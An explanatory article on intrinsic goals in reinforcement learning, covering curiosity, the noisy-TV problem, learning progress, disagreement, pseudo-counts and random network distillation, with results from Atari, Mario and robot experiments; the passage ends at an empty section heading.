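# Intrinsic goals for artificial agents, and whether they produce exploration and complex behaviour

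## Goals that need no hand-written reward, and how to tell whether they work

An intrinsic goal is an objective that an artificial agent computes from its own experience, such as how surprising its last observation was, how many options it has open, or how rarely it has seen anything like its current situation. Nobody has to describe a task to the agent. Researchers hope that agents with such goals will explore their surroundings and learn complex behaviour, some of which will be useful when they are later given a real task. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error.

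### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with rewards

In reinforcement learning an agent (a game-playing program, say, or the controller of a robot) deals with an environment in steps. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its rule for picking actions from observations is its policy, and learning means adjusting the policy so that more reward comes in. Since an action may pay off only much later, "more" needs a definition. The usual one is the expected value of a discounted sum,

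r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Reinforcement learning theory does not specify where the reward comes from. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, counts this as a strength, because the same learning algorithms work whatever the reward measures. But in practice a person has to write the reward, and for most tasks that is harder than it sounds.

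A reward for backgammon is easy to write, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) remark in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that other problems can take considerable ingenuity, and the work starts again with every new problem. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dish-washing robot. An engineer could reward it for clean dishes per minute, but only unbroken ones should count. Perhaps delicate glasses should earn more than plates, and the robot should also save energy and be quiet. Each of these goals needs a weight, and the choice of weights is arbitrary. If somebody then moves the robot to a student canteen that has no delicate glassware, the reward no longer fits the job.

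Rewards can also be too rare to learn from. Suppose a reward arrives only after ten right actions in a row, with four choices at each step. A random try succeeds once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. If every try runs its full ten actions, the agent needs about ten million actions to see a single reward. Until then every reward is zero, so the algorithm has no basis for ranking one policy above another. With twenty actions, the odds fall to about one in a trillion. Real environments are usually easier, since several routes may lead to the reward and one wrong step seldom sends the agent back to the start. Still, *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) opens by naming sparse rewards as a central obstacle for the field.

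### One formula for every environment

An intrinsic reward is the number an agent receives at each step under an intrinsic goal. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines it as a reward computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without using hidden properties of the environment. A task reward, such as a game score, is one that people write for a particular task.

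An intrinsic reward can be as simple as minus the logarithm of how often similar observations have come up so far, which is high for rare observations and low for common ones. The same formula works in a maze, in a submarine game and on a robot's camera, so nobody has to write a new one for each. It also produces a number at every step, so the agent doesn't go ten million steps with only zeros for reward. The formula would therefore solve both problems if what it rewards is worth doing, which experiments have to settle.

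People disagree about which rewards count as intrinsic. Moreno-Bote and colleagues call a reward intrinsic when it depends on the agent's own policy, so that what is rewarded changes as the agent learns, and extrinsic when it depends only on the situation and the action. Barto doubts that there is a clear line. On his evolutionary account, eating serves reproduction directly, play serves it through a long and uncertain chain of effects, and most rewards lie somewhere in between. Belikov's definition is the most convenient for engineering, because it counts a reward as intrinsic if the designer can specify it without knowing anything about the task.

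Such a reward can be the agent's whole objective or an aid to learning a task. As an aid, researchers add it to the task reward as an exploration bonus or use it for pretraining, the phase of training before the task is known. Success as an aid doesn't show that the reward would work as the whole objective, because an agent that finishes a game with the help of a bonus also had the game's score to guide it.

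### From monkeys and infants to machines

Psychologists studied intrinsic motivation before computer scientists did. Around 1950 Harry Harlow and his colleagues found that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at a mechanical puzzle, and learn to unlatch it, without any food or water as a reward. As Barto recounts, this conflicted with the leading theory of the day, in which animals act to reduce needs such as hunger and thirst, and everything else gains its value by association with those needs. Hungry rats also sometimes preferred exploring a new space to eating, and children explore so soon after birth that they have hardly had time to learn the association. Researchers would like machines to explore the way infants do when they shake an object, taste it and throw it across the room. The analogy is limited, because evolution had a very long time to shape what infants find interesting, and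 a researcher's formula has not gone through that process.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, brought curiosity into reinforcement learning as the desire to improve a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of actions. In earlier work he had rewarded the controller whenever the model's prediction failed, but if part of the world is random, predictions about it keep failing, and the controller keeps going back there although it has nothing to learn. So he rewarded improvement in the reliability of the predictions instead. In an artificial world of 100 states, where some reactions were random, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search.

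Chentanez and colleagues focused more on skills than on prediction. Their simulated playroom held a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that cried out only if the room was dark, the music was playing and the bell rang. Making the monkey cry out took 14 actions from the starting state. Two agents received a task reward only when the monkey cried out. One of them also received an intrinsic reward whenever a change in light or sound was unexpected, and this reward shrank as the agent learned to cause that change. This agent learned to use the light switch early, moved on to harder effects, and could use each skill it had learned as if it were a single action. Averaged over 100 repetitions, it learned the monkey task far more easily than the other agent.

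It's a nice result, but the designers decided beforehand that changes in light and sound were the interesting events, and the path to the monkey consisted of exactly such changes. The experiment shows that intermediate goals help when somebody has picked the right kind, but it doesn't show that a formula would have found them.

### Entropy and mutual information

Many intrinsic goals use two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

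H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

An agent's location has an entropy of log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits, if the agent is equally likely to be in any of ten places, and zero if it always stays in one place.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X once Y is known. If an agent sets a switch to on or off by coin toss and a lamp always follows the switch, the switch and lamp share 1 bit of information. If the wire between them is cut, they share none. Empowerment, a goal that rewards influence over what comes next, applies this formula to actions and the observations that follow them. With natural logarithms in place of log₂, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

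### Measuring exploration

High intrinsic reward shows only that the agent's training worked. Testing whether the agent also explores or develops complex behaviour requires a measure independent of that reward.

The simplest measure of exploration is state coverage, the share of possible situations the agent has visited, such as rooms in a game or squares on a map. It's easy to interpret, but it requires a person who knows the map. Two more general measures work without such a person. The entropy of the agent's observations measures how varied its experience was, and information gain measures how much that experience reduced uncertainty about the rules by which one situation leads to another.

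Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, computed both from recordings of agents in three Atari games and in Minecraft, over two billion steps in total. They shrank each frame to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness and then counted how often each tiny picture occurred. These are some of their Minecraft figures, where the task was to collect wood:

| Agent | Entropy of observations (nats) | Information gain | Task reward per step |
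|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 9.41 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Acts at random | 16.23 | 0.0583 | 0.0012 |
| Trained on the task reward | 15.38 | 0.0502 | 0.0012 |
| Trained on curiosity alone | 14.80 | 0.0345 | 0.0013 |

The random agent scores highest on both measures of exploration, entropy and information gain. With 12 million frames per agent, the highest possible entropy is ln 12,000,000, or 16.30 nats. The random agent comes close to this maximum because nearly every frame it saw counted as a new picture, and moving the camera is enough to produce new pictures. Matusch and colleagues suspect that its information gain would drop if similar views were coded together. The results seem more sensible in the Atari game Breakout, where entropy is 7.9 nats for the random agent and about 16 for agents with curiosity alone.

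So these measures depend heavily on which differences between observations they count, and a figure for exploration means very little without the random policy's figure next to it. The comparison should also include an agent that does nothing, since that agent reached 9.41 nats in Minecraft just from what passed in front of it. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that coverage, though a useful proxy, doesn't specify what an agent should learn about its world.

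### Judging complex behaviour

One way to judge behaviour is to watch it. Moreno-Bote and colleagues show a simulated four-legged "ant" whose goal is to keep its future actions and movements as varied as possible. It walks, turns, spins and jumps, while an ant with a task reward for speed to the right ends up only running to the right. The difference is obvious on video, but nobody can rank twenty agents that way. The argument is also a little circular, because the goal rewards variety and the variety is then used as evidence that the goal works. Random twitching is varied as well, so the comparison must include a random policy here too.

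The alternative is to judge the agent by a task score it never saw. The experimenter lets the agent play for intrinsic reward alone and records its score separately. A high score is strong evidence that the intrinsic reward works, because the agent was not trained to raise that score. The significance of a low score depends on the game. Matusch and colleagues note that the method suits games like Mario, where play is linear, but may fail where there are many possible things to do.

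Across 26 pairings of agent and environment, the entropy of an agent's observations correlated more strongly with similarity to human players (0.89) than with task reward (0.54). In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, none of the study's three intrinsic measures correlated with task reward above 0.19. One curiosity agent's observations there had higher entropy than the random agent's (7.9 nats against 7.2), but it earned essentially no points.

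"Similarity to human players" calls for caution, though. It means the overlap between the sets of tiny pictures that the agent and the humans saw. The highest overlap in any environment was 3.5 per cent, partly because each Atari agent contributed about four hundred times as many frames as the humans. It's also unclear what instructions the players had.

### Usefulness for a later task

The remaining measure is whether training on intrinsic reward helps an agent learn tasks afterwards. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) made this a standard test, with four tasks each for a simulated walker, four-legged robot and robot arm. An agent first trains on intrinsic reward alone for up to two million steps. It then receives the task reward and has 100,000 steps to adapt. Its score is a percentage of what an agent reaches after two million steps of training on the task itself.

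The best methods reached 40 to 70 per cent. The other baseline was a network with no pretraining that also got 100,000 steps on the task. When agents received the positions of their bodies directly instead of camera images, this baseline was competitive with most of the pretrained networks. Longer pretraining didn't reliably help either, and in 9 of 18 experiments it made no difference or did harm.

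An agent can explore well and still get a poor result here, because the policy, world model or recorded data carried over from the first phase can each fail for its own reasons. Reusing recorded data, for instance, often requires being able to compute the new reward on it, as *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* points out. Laskin and colleagues suspect that better ways of adapting the agent might improve some of their own poor results. The choice of tasks also affects the result, because tests of walking and running favour goals that get a body moving. Barto therefore wants agents judged by their performance over whole collections of tasks.

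Keller and colleagues divide each score by that of an agent trained on the task and also plot a random control. Both are necessary, because a score of 50 per cent of the trained agent's is impressive if random behaviour gets 5 per cent, but barely better than random if it gets 48 per cent. Other agents can sometimes outscore the trained agent, especially when rewards are very rare, as in Montezuma's Revenge. In the recordings of that game that Matusch and colleagues analysed, the agent trained on the game score alone earned 0.0003 points per step, the same as the random agent, while an agent with a second kind of curiosity and no access to the score earned 0.2163.

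## Curiosity as the only reward in 54 games and simulations

Before 2018, researchers had mostly tested curiosity alongside a task reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested curiosity as the only reward in nearly all of its 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two robot simulations (a four-legged "ant" and a juggling task), a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. The researchers recorded the game scores but did not give them to the agents. The exception was the mazes, where agents also got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

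### Reward for a wrong prediction

The agent sees an observation x and takes an action a, and the game moves on to the next observation x′. One network, φ, turns x′ into a list of 512 numbers, its features. A second network, f, tries to predict that list from x and a. The agent's reward is the squared error of the prediction:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Suppose there are only two features, and f predicts (1, 3) when the right answer is (2, 5). The reward is 1² + 2² = 5. After training on this example, f might predict (1.8, 4.9), which would earn the agent only 0.05. So the reward is high in places where the agent has rarely been or where actions have complicated effects, and it shrinks as f's predictions improve. Meanwhile, the policy keeps learning to find the places where f is still wrong.

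A reward that keeps changing makes learning unstable. Burda and colleagues dealt with this partly by rescaling the reward during training and collecting experience from many copies of a game at once, usually 128.

### Four ways to describe a screen

An agent rewarded for its error in predicting the screen pixel by pixel can get stuck watching things that don't matter to it. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. The agent can never predict where every leaf will be, so its error stays high and it keeps watching. Good features would leave out the leaves but include whatever the agent controls, as well as things it doesn't control that could affect it, such as a car with another driver that could hit it.

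Their solution is an inverse dynamics model, a network that receives two consecutive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. If Mario has moved left, the action was probably "left", so Mario's position helps with the prediction and ends up in the features. The leaves don't help, so training doesn't push the network to represent them.

To test this, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of an agent's view with white noise in a maze from the game Doom. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels struggled, although it had solved the same maze without the noise. (Both agents also had a task reward for reaching the goal.)

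But the car doesn't help predict the agent's action either, so this training doesn't push the network to represent it. Burda and colleagues also warn that the features may miss important things outside the agent's immediate control.

They compared inverse-dynamics features with three alternatives. One was raw pixels. Another was a random network, whose weights stay as they were at the start, and the last was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a screen into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the screen. Ideally features are stable (the same screen always gives the same numbers), compact (few numbers and little irrelevant detail) and sufficient (nothing important is missing). None of the four is certain to have all of these properties:

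| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient | Results without a task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes | Poor in every environment compared |
| Random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Better than a random agent in 70% of Atari games |
| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe | Better than a random agent in 75% of Atari games |
| Variational autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes | Equal to or worse than the random and inverse-dynamics features, and somewhat unstable |

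It's odd that an untrained network does this well. Burda and colleagues suggest that these games may be visually simpler than people thought. The learned features did have an advantage on new levels of Mario. After practice on the first level, agents with inverse-dynamics features had a head start on both later levels tested. Agents with random features had a head start on only one, and none on the level with a different colour scheme.

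### What the agents learned to do

Seventy-five per cent of the Atari games is 36 out of 48. For most of the training time the figures were lower, at 71 per cent with inverse-dynamics features and 67 per cent with random ones. A random agent is also a weak baseline, and these percentages don't show by how much the curious agents outscored it. Some scored about as well as agents trained on the score, while others stayed close to random.

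In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Every hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, so a curious agent has a reason to keep hitting them and collects points along the way. In Pong the agent's rallies got longer while its score levelled off, because it had learned to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win.

In two-player Pong, Burda and colleagues had curious agents that shared part of their network control both paddles. The rallies became so long that they broke the emulator, which started cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the controls. The juggling robot learned to hit the balls that came within reach, and the ant developed something like walking. The only evidence for the ant's gait is a video, because its built-in score measures progress along a track and a curious ant may walk in any direction.

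The Mario result is the most impressive. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues' curious agent got through a little over 30 per cent of the first level. A pit at 38 per cent stopped it, because jumping across takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that always falls in never finds out that there's anything on the other side. Burda and colleagues trained an agent for a hundred times as long with a better learning algorithm, and it passed several levels. When they increased the number of parallel games from 128 to 2,048, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

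With 2,048 games, each update of the networks draws on 16 times as much experience, and Burda and colleagues say they aren't claiming efficiency. But the result shows that the reward didn't run out after the first level. An agent rewarded only for prediction error kept finding more of the game as the training improved.

In other games, including Atlantis and IceHockey, a curious agent can do worse than a random one. Either the score in these games has little to do with what the agent explores, or the agent explores badly, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

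### How much of the result belongs to the games

Reinforcement learning programs usually receive a signal when an episode ends, for instance because the player has died, and they count no reward after that point. This signal carries information about the task. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive will score well in Breakout, because it has to hit the ball to stay alive.

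Curiosity could work the same way by accident, because its reward is a squared error, which is never negative. With a constant reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that never dies can expect a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while one that dies after ten steps gets about 9.6. An agent trained on this reward would learn to survive even though the reward has nothing to do with surprise.

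So they removed the signal that marks the end of a game. When the player died, the game restarted and the agent treated the opening screen as the next observation. Dying then reduced the agent's reward only if the agent could predict what followed. The agents still avoided dying, because it returned them to the opening, which they had seen most often and could predict best.

This closes the obvious leak, but the games' design seems to leave a less obvious one. Designers chose to send dead players back to the beginning, which works as a punishment for a curious agent because it has already seen those screens. The layout also guides the agent. In Mario, the new scenery and the end of the level both lie beyond the enemies and pits, so an agent rewarded for unfamiliar screens has to learn to dodge and jump, the same skills the game teaches human players.

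Burda and colleagues give much the same explanation. Game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at leading people through a series of new experiences, so an agent that seeks novelty often scores points too. This is plausible, and it makes the 75 per cent hard to interpret. All 48 games had designers, so the study doesn't show how a curious agent would do in an environment that nobody designed to be interesting.

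In an April 2026 talk, Reece Keller, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, showed a simulated swimmer whose reward was this kind of curiosity, as Hadi reports in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*. The swimmer twitched its joints in place and never went near a ball it could have played with. Twitching already produced enough prediction error in the world model that nothing pushed the policy towards more structured behaviour.

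This evidence is one video without any numbers. Curiosity doesn't always fail with simulated bodies, since the ant did learn to walk. But a simulated swimmer can keep twitching indefinitely, whereas an agent playing Mario soon runs out of new screens if it only jumps on the spot.

### The noisy-TV problem

A more basic problem is randomness, the reason Schmidhuber gave up prediction error as a reward in 1991.

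Suppose an agent has two buttons. One flips a fair coin, coded 0 or 1, and the other opens a door. If the model predicts p for the coin, its expected squared error is

½p² + ½(1 − p)²

The expected squared error is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Practice can't reduce it further, so the coin keeps giving a reward of 0.25 per flip. The door always opens, which is coded as 1. If the model begins by predicting 0 and halves its error with each try, the door gives rewards of 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and so on, which add up to 1.33. Six flips of the coin give 1.5 on average, more than the door will ever give in total.

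Noise on a screen is worse because each pixel that is black or white at random adds another 0.25 to the reward. An agent that predicts raw pixels would receive a reward of 1,764 at every step from a screen of 84 × 84 such pixels. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem because a television showing static would hold a curious agent's attention forever.

Burda and colleagues didn't see this happen in their games, so they built a case where it would. They used a nine-room maze with the goal in the room furthest from where the agent started. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but with curiosity it typically learned to find it every time. Then they put a television on the wall and gave the agent an action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both random features and inverse-dynamics features. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently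 if training ran for long enough, but they had a task reward to draw them away from the television, which an agent with curiosity alone would lack.

Inverse-dynamics features are meant to filter out irrelevant noise. They might have filtered out the television if it had changed channels by itself, but here the agent controls it with a remote. A new picture is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button, so the features encode the picture. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) identifies this as the case where the filter fails.

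The trap doesn't require randomness. They give the example of a robot arm that pushes a bunch of keys around. Physics determines where each key ends up, but predicting it is so hard that the agent could play with the same keys indefinitely. A model that is too small or lacks some of the relevant information has the same problem with much simpler things.

The harm done by the noise seems to vary a lot. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent that earns a bonus for unfamiliar observations with one that simply trains to reach a given goal. The agent with the bonus spent two to four times as long in the room with the television, but its success rate fell by only about 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the other agent.

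Its state coverage was also much higher, at 0.91 against 0.36, because the different pictures on the television counted as different states. High coverage in that maze therefore partly measured how much the agent had watched the television. By contrast, *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent without a task reward that covered a whole 256 × 256 grid despite a noisy region.

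### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber addressed this by rewarding learning progress, the model's error before an update minus its error after. The reward for the coin is then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The reward for the door is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on the first try, about 0.19 on the second, and soon almost zero.

This solves the problem on paper, but progress is hard to measure when the observations are images. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to do it. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried a simple one that same year. They compared the current model with the model from k updates earlier and rewarded the difference in how likely each model considered what had just happened:

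r = log p_new(x′ | x, a) − log p_old(x′ | x, a)

With k = 1, this worked as a bonus in two of four simulated control tasks. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, the model learned the simple physics so quickly that the reward dropped to exactly zero and exploration suffered. In a swimming task, the reward didn't produce enough exploration either. Plain surprise, −log p(x′ | x, a) under the current model, did well in all four. But the physics in these tasks had no randomness, so the agent couldn't get stuck seeking out unpredictable outcomes.

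Achiam and Sastry also defend surprise as a reward in noisy worlds, arguing that the agent seeks only noise once its model has learned everything else, and that by then it may well have found the task reward. This is a reasonable defence of curiosity as an aid, but it doesn't apply to an agent whose only objective is curiosity. That agent has no task reward to find and will eventually reach the stage where only noise is rewarding.

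Later versions are more practical. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) uses a slowly changing average of the model's past weights as the old model. Its agent sat in the middle of a virtual room and could turn to watch spheres that stood still, moved back and forth, moved at random, chased each other or played peekaboo with it. The agent divided its attention among the complicated but learnable behaviours and didn't get stuck on the random ones. It also learned a better world model than agents that used disagreement or a bonus for novelty.

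Hou, An and Du (2025) don't use the old model in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They train a second network to estimate how large the model's error would have been before its last update, and the reward is this estimate minus the current error. On pure noise, the reward averages zero. In tests with added noise, their agent explored more of a maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents with the other kinds of curiosity they tried. The drawback is that the method has to train the extra network and store past errors for it to learn from. Their proof that the reward tracks information gain also assumes that noise follows the same bell curve everywhere, and they acknowledge that other cases are difficult to analyse.

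### Rewarding disagreement

Pathak and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2019. They train five prediction models instead of one, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience, and use the variance of the five predictions as the reward. The predictions differ in unfamiliar places, where the models have had little training data, and agree where the agent has plenty of experience. With enough experience they agree even on random events such as a coin flip, because all five models converge on the best prediction, 0.5.

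The models take time to agree on noise. If each model estimates the coin from its own n flips, the variance of the estimates is 0.25/n. After 100 flips the variance is 0.0025, a hundredth of the reward that prediction error would still give. So the coin attracts the agent at first, then less as the flips accumulate. Hou and colleagues criticise this early phase, in which methods that estimate uncertainty waste a lot of experience on noise before they can filter it out.

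The tests supported the argument. In one, images of the digit 0 always led to another 0, while images of the digit 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward from prediction error stayed higher for the 1s however much the agent had seen, while disagreement fell to almost zero for both. In the maze with the television, disagreement did better than prediction error, and without the television the two did about equally well. Disagreement also did better in Atari games that randomly repeated the agent's previous action.

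Pathak and colleagues then tested disagreement as the only reward on a real robot arm, in a setting that no game designer had shaped. After 700 interactions with objects, the arm touched objects it had never seen in about 67 per cent of its attempts, against 17 per cent for random movement and 1 per cent for an agent with prediction-error curiosity. The comparison with prediction error isn't quite fair, because the disagreement reward also let the team train the policy by a more direct method, which probably explains some of the difference.

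Several models need more computation than one. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports 26.47 million parameters for an ensemble and 2.65 million for a single prediction model. But the ensemble in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) adds little computation, because it consists of small models that predict one step ahead inside a shared world model.

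An agent that doesn't get stuck watching the television can still behave repetitively. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, compared agents with young zebrafish whose swimming had no effect on what they saw. The fish alternated between bursts of effort and giving up. According to Hadi, the agents rewarded for prediction error, disagreement or learning progress all settled into a single habit, such as swimming at full power the whole time or not at all. Similarity to a fish is an unusual measure of exploration, but an agent that only ever does one thing would also do badly on most other measures.

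### Measuring progress without retraining

Measuring learning progress normally requires updating a network to find out whether it learned anything from an observation, which is slow. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, try to avoid these updates by using in-context learning. This is the ability of models such as those behind chatbots to get better at a task as examples accumulate in their input, while their weights stay fixed. They hide an observation from the model's input and reward the agent according to how much worse the model then predicts everything that came after it.

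They also prove that the expected value of surprise is the information gain plus the entropy of the noise, which makes it a flawed reward. Flipping a fair coin gives 1 bit of surprise, and so does trying a new switch that is equally likely to work or be broken. The switch's bit is all information gain, because trying it shows whether it works, while the coin's bit is all noise. A reward for surprise is the same for both on the first try, and higher for the coin on later tries.

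Their main theoretical result is that no reward built from a finite number of such a model's predictions equals the information gain in every environment. Their own reward differs from the information gain when one observation helps predict the next without improving the model. For example, seeing a ball in mid-air helps predict where it will be a moment later, even if the model already captures the physics perfectly. This error disappears when the result of each action doesn't depend on the previous situation, as in a series of separate experiments.

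In the code-breaking game Mastermind, an agent rewarded for surprise was nearly optimal as long as the feedback was reliable. When one colour gave random feedback, the same reward produced worse results than random guessing, while the new reward still worked well. The pattern was the same in a game about discovering the effects of potions. In a third test, where the agent had to estimate an unknown function from noisy measurements, the surprise reward drew it to the noisiest areas.

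The new reward has drawbacks. The model first needs training on random play in many environments of the same kind, so somebody has to know roughly what the agent will face. Its predictions may also get worse once the agent stops acting at random, which is what the reward is meant to make it do. The reward is only available at the end of an episode, when the predictions can be checked against what happened later. The proof that the reward approaches the information gain doesn't apply to Mario or the maze with the television, because what the agent sees next in them depends on where it already is.

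## Curiosity as a bonus in games with rare rewards

An intrinsic reward can also have the more modest job of helping an agent find a task reward. Researchers then add it to the task reward as an exploration bonus:

r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

The weight β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the task reward. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can either walk straight to a task reward of 1, which takes 50 steps, or keep exploring unfamiliar rooms for an intrinsic reward of 0.02 per step. At the start of the walk, the task reward is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and exploring is worth up to 0.02β/(1 − 0.99) = 2β. With β = 1 the agent keeps exploring, and with β = 0.1 it collects the task reward. But if β is tiny, the bonus may be lost in the errors of the network's estimates, leaving the agent to wander until it scores by chance.

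People usually find β by trial and error, even though intrinsic goals were supposed to spare them the work of designing a reward for each task.

### Counting visits

A simple bonus for novelty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state. It is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The bonus uses a square root because the error of an estimate based on n samples shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the bonus is large where the agent still knows little.

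How fast the bonus shrinks affects how much the agent explores. Over 100 visits, a bonus of 1/√n adds up to 18.6, and a bonus of 1/n to only 5.2. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that bonuses shrinking as fast as 1/n can't guarantee near-optimal learning, because the agent explores too little. The paper also shows that the information gain from a single observation shrinks at least that fast, so a bonus for immediate information gain has the same weakness.

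Counting works in a small maze, but an agent that plays from the screen almost never sees exactly the same picture twice. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they compute from a density model, a model that estimates how probable a screen is given all the screens so far. Call this probability ρ just before the model learns from a screen, and ρ′ just after. A model that simply kept counts, with N visits to this screen out of n in total, would give

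ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

and this formula also works for a model that doesn't keep counts. If learning from a screen once raises its probability from 2 to 3 per cent, N is 0.02 × 0.97/0.01 = 1.94 and the bonus is 0.72. If the probability only rises from 2 to 2.01 per cent, N is about 196 and the bonus is 0.07. So a screen counts as new when a single look at it changes the model a lot.

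They tested this in Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a road. The agent waited for 250,000 frames, walked up for 250,000, and then did both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew with further crossings, even though the cars were in different places. The pseudo-count was only a fraction of the true count. It also rose slightly while the chicken was waiting, because the screens look alike.

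The method became famous for its results on Montezuma's Revenge. The game's first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and most agents before 2016 scored close to zero. With pseudo-counts and β = 0.05, the agent learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached a steady 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The bonus also helped a second learning algorithm, reducing the number of Atari games in which it failed to score at least 50 per cent above random play from 15 to 10, out of 60. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) computed pseudo-counts with neural networks.

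### Random network distillation

A density model for images is a lot of machinery for deciding whether a screen is new. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed something simpler. A target network, whose random weights never change, turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). A predictor network learns to produce the same list from the same screen, and its error is the bonus:

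r_intrinsic = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but the predictor learns them only for screens like those the agent has already seen, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar screen. In a test with handwritten digits, the predictor trained on many zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of that other digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new images of the same digit.

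Random network distillation (RND) differs in one important way from curiosity with random features, where the network has to predict the features of the next screen. The RND predictor gets the screen itself. It sees how the coin landed before it has to answer, so a coin flip can't keep its error high. (A television with an endless supply of new pictures could presumably still distract the agent for as long as the pictures look unfamiliar.)

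Burda and colleagues also let the agent's estimate of future novelty continue past a death, since the agent can go on exploring in the next game. They ended its estimate of future points at death, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. They used a discount factor of 0.99 for novelty and 0.999 for points. Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are hundreds of steps apart, and a reward 500 steps away keeps 61 per cent of its value at 0.999 but less than 1 per cent at 0.99.

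These are the average scores at the end of training:

| Game | No bonus | Bonus for error in predicting the next screen | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

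In 2018, random network distillation (RND) was, as far as Burda and colleagues knew, the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's memory. One run visited all 24 rooms, passed the first level once and reached 17,500 points. Even without access to the score, RND agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and one found 21. Most runs took 1.97 billion frames of practice, which is more than a year of play at 60 frames per second.

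The agent with the prediction-error bonus got stuck on an unintended source of randomness, an instance of the noisy-TV problem. The researchers had set the games to repeat the agent's last action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Near a doorway, this made it impossible to predict which room the agent would be in next, so the agent kept earning the bonus by going back and forth between two rooms.

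Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept seeking out danger, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that it did this because such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in its experience. The agent also failed to save keys for later. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last two doors are one behind the other. To finish the level, the agent has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would give it points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points.

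### Forgetting the way back

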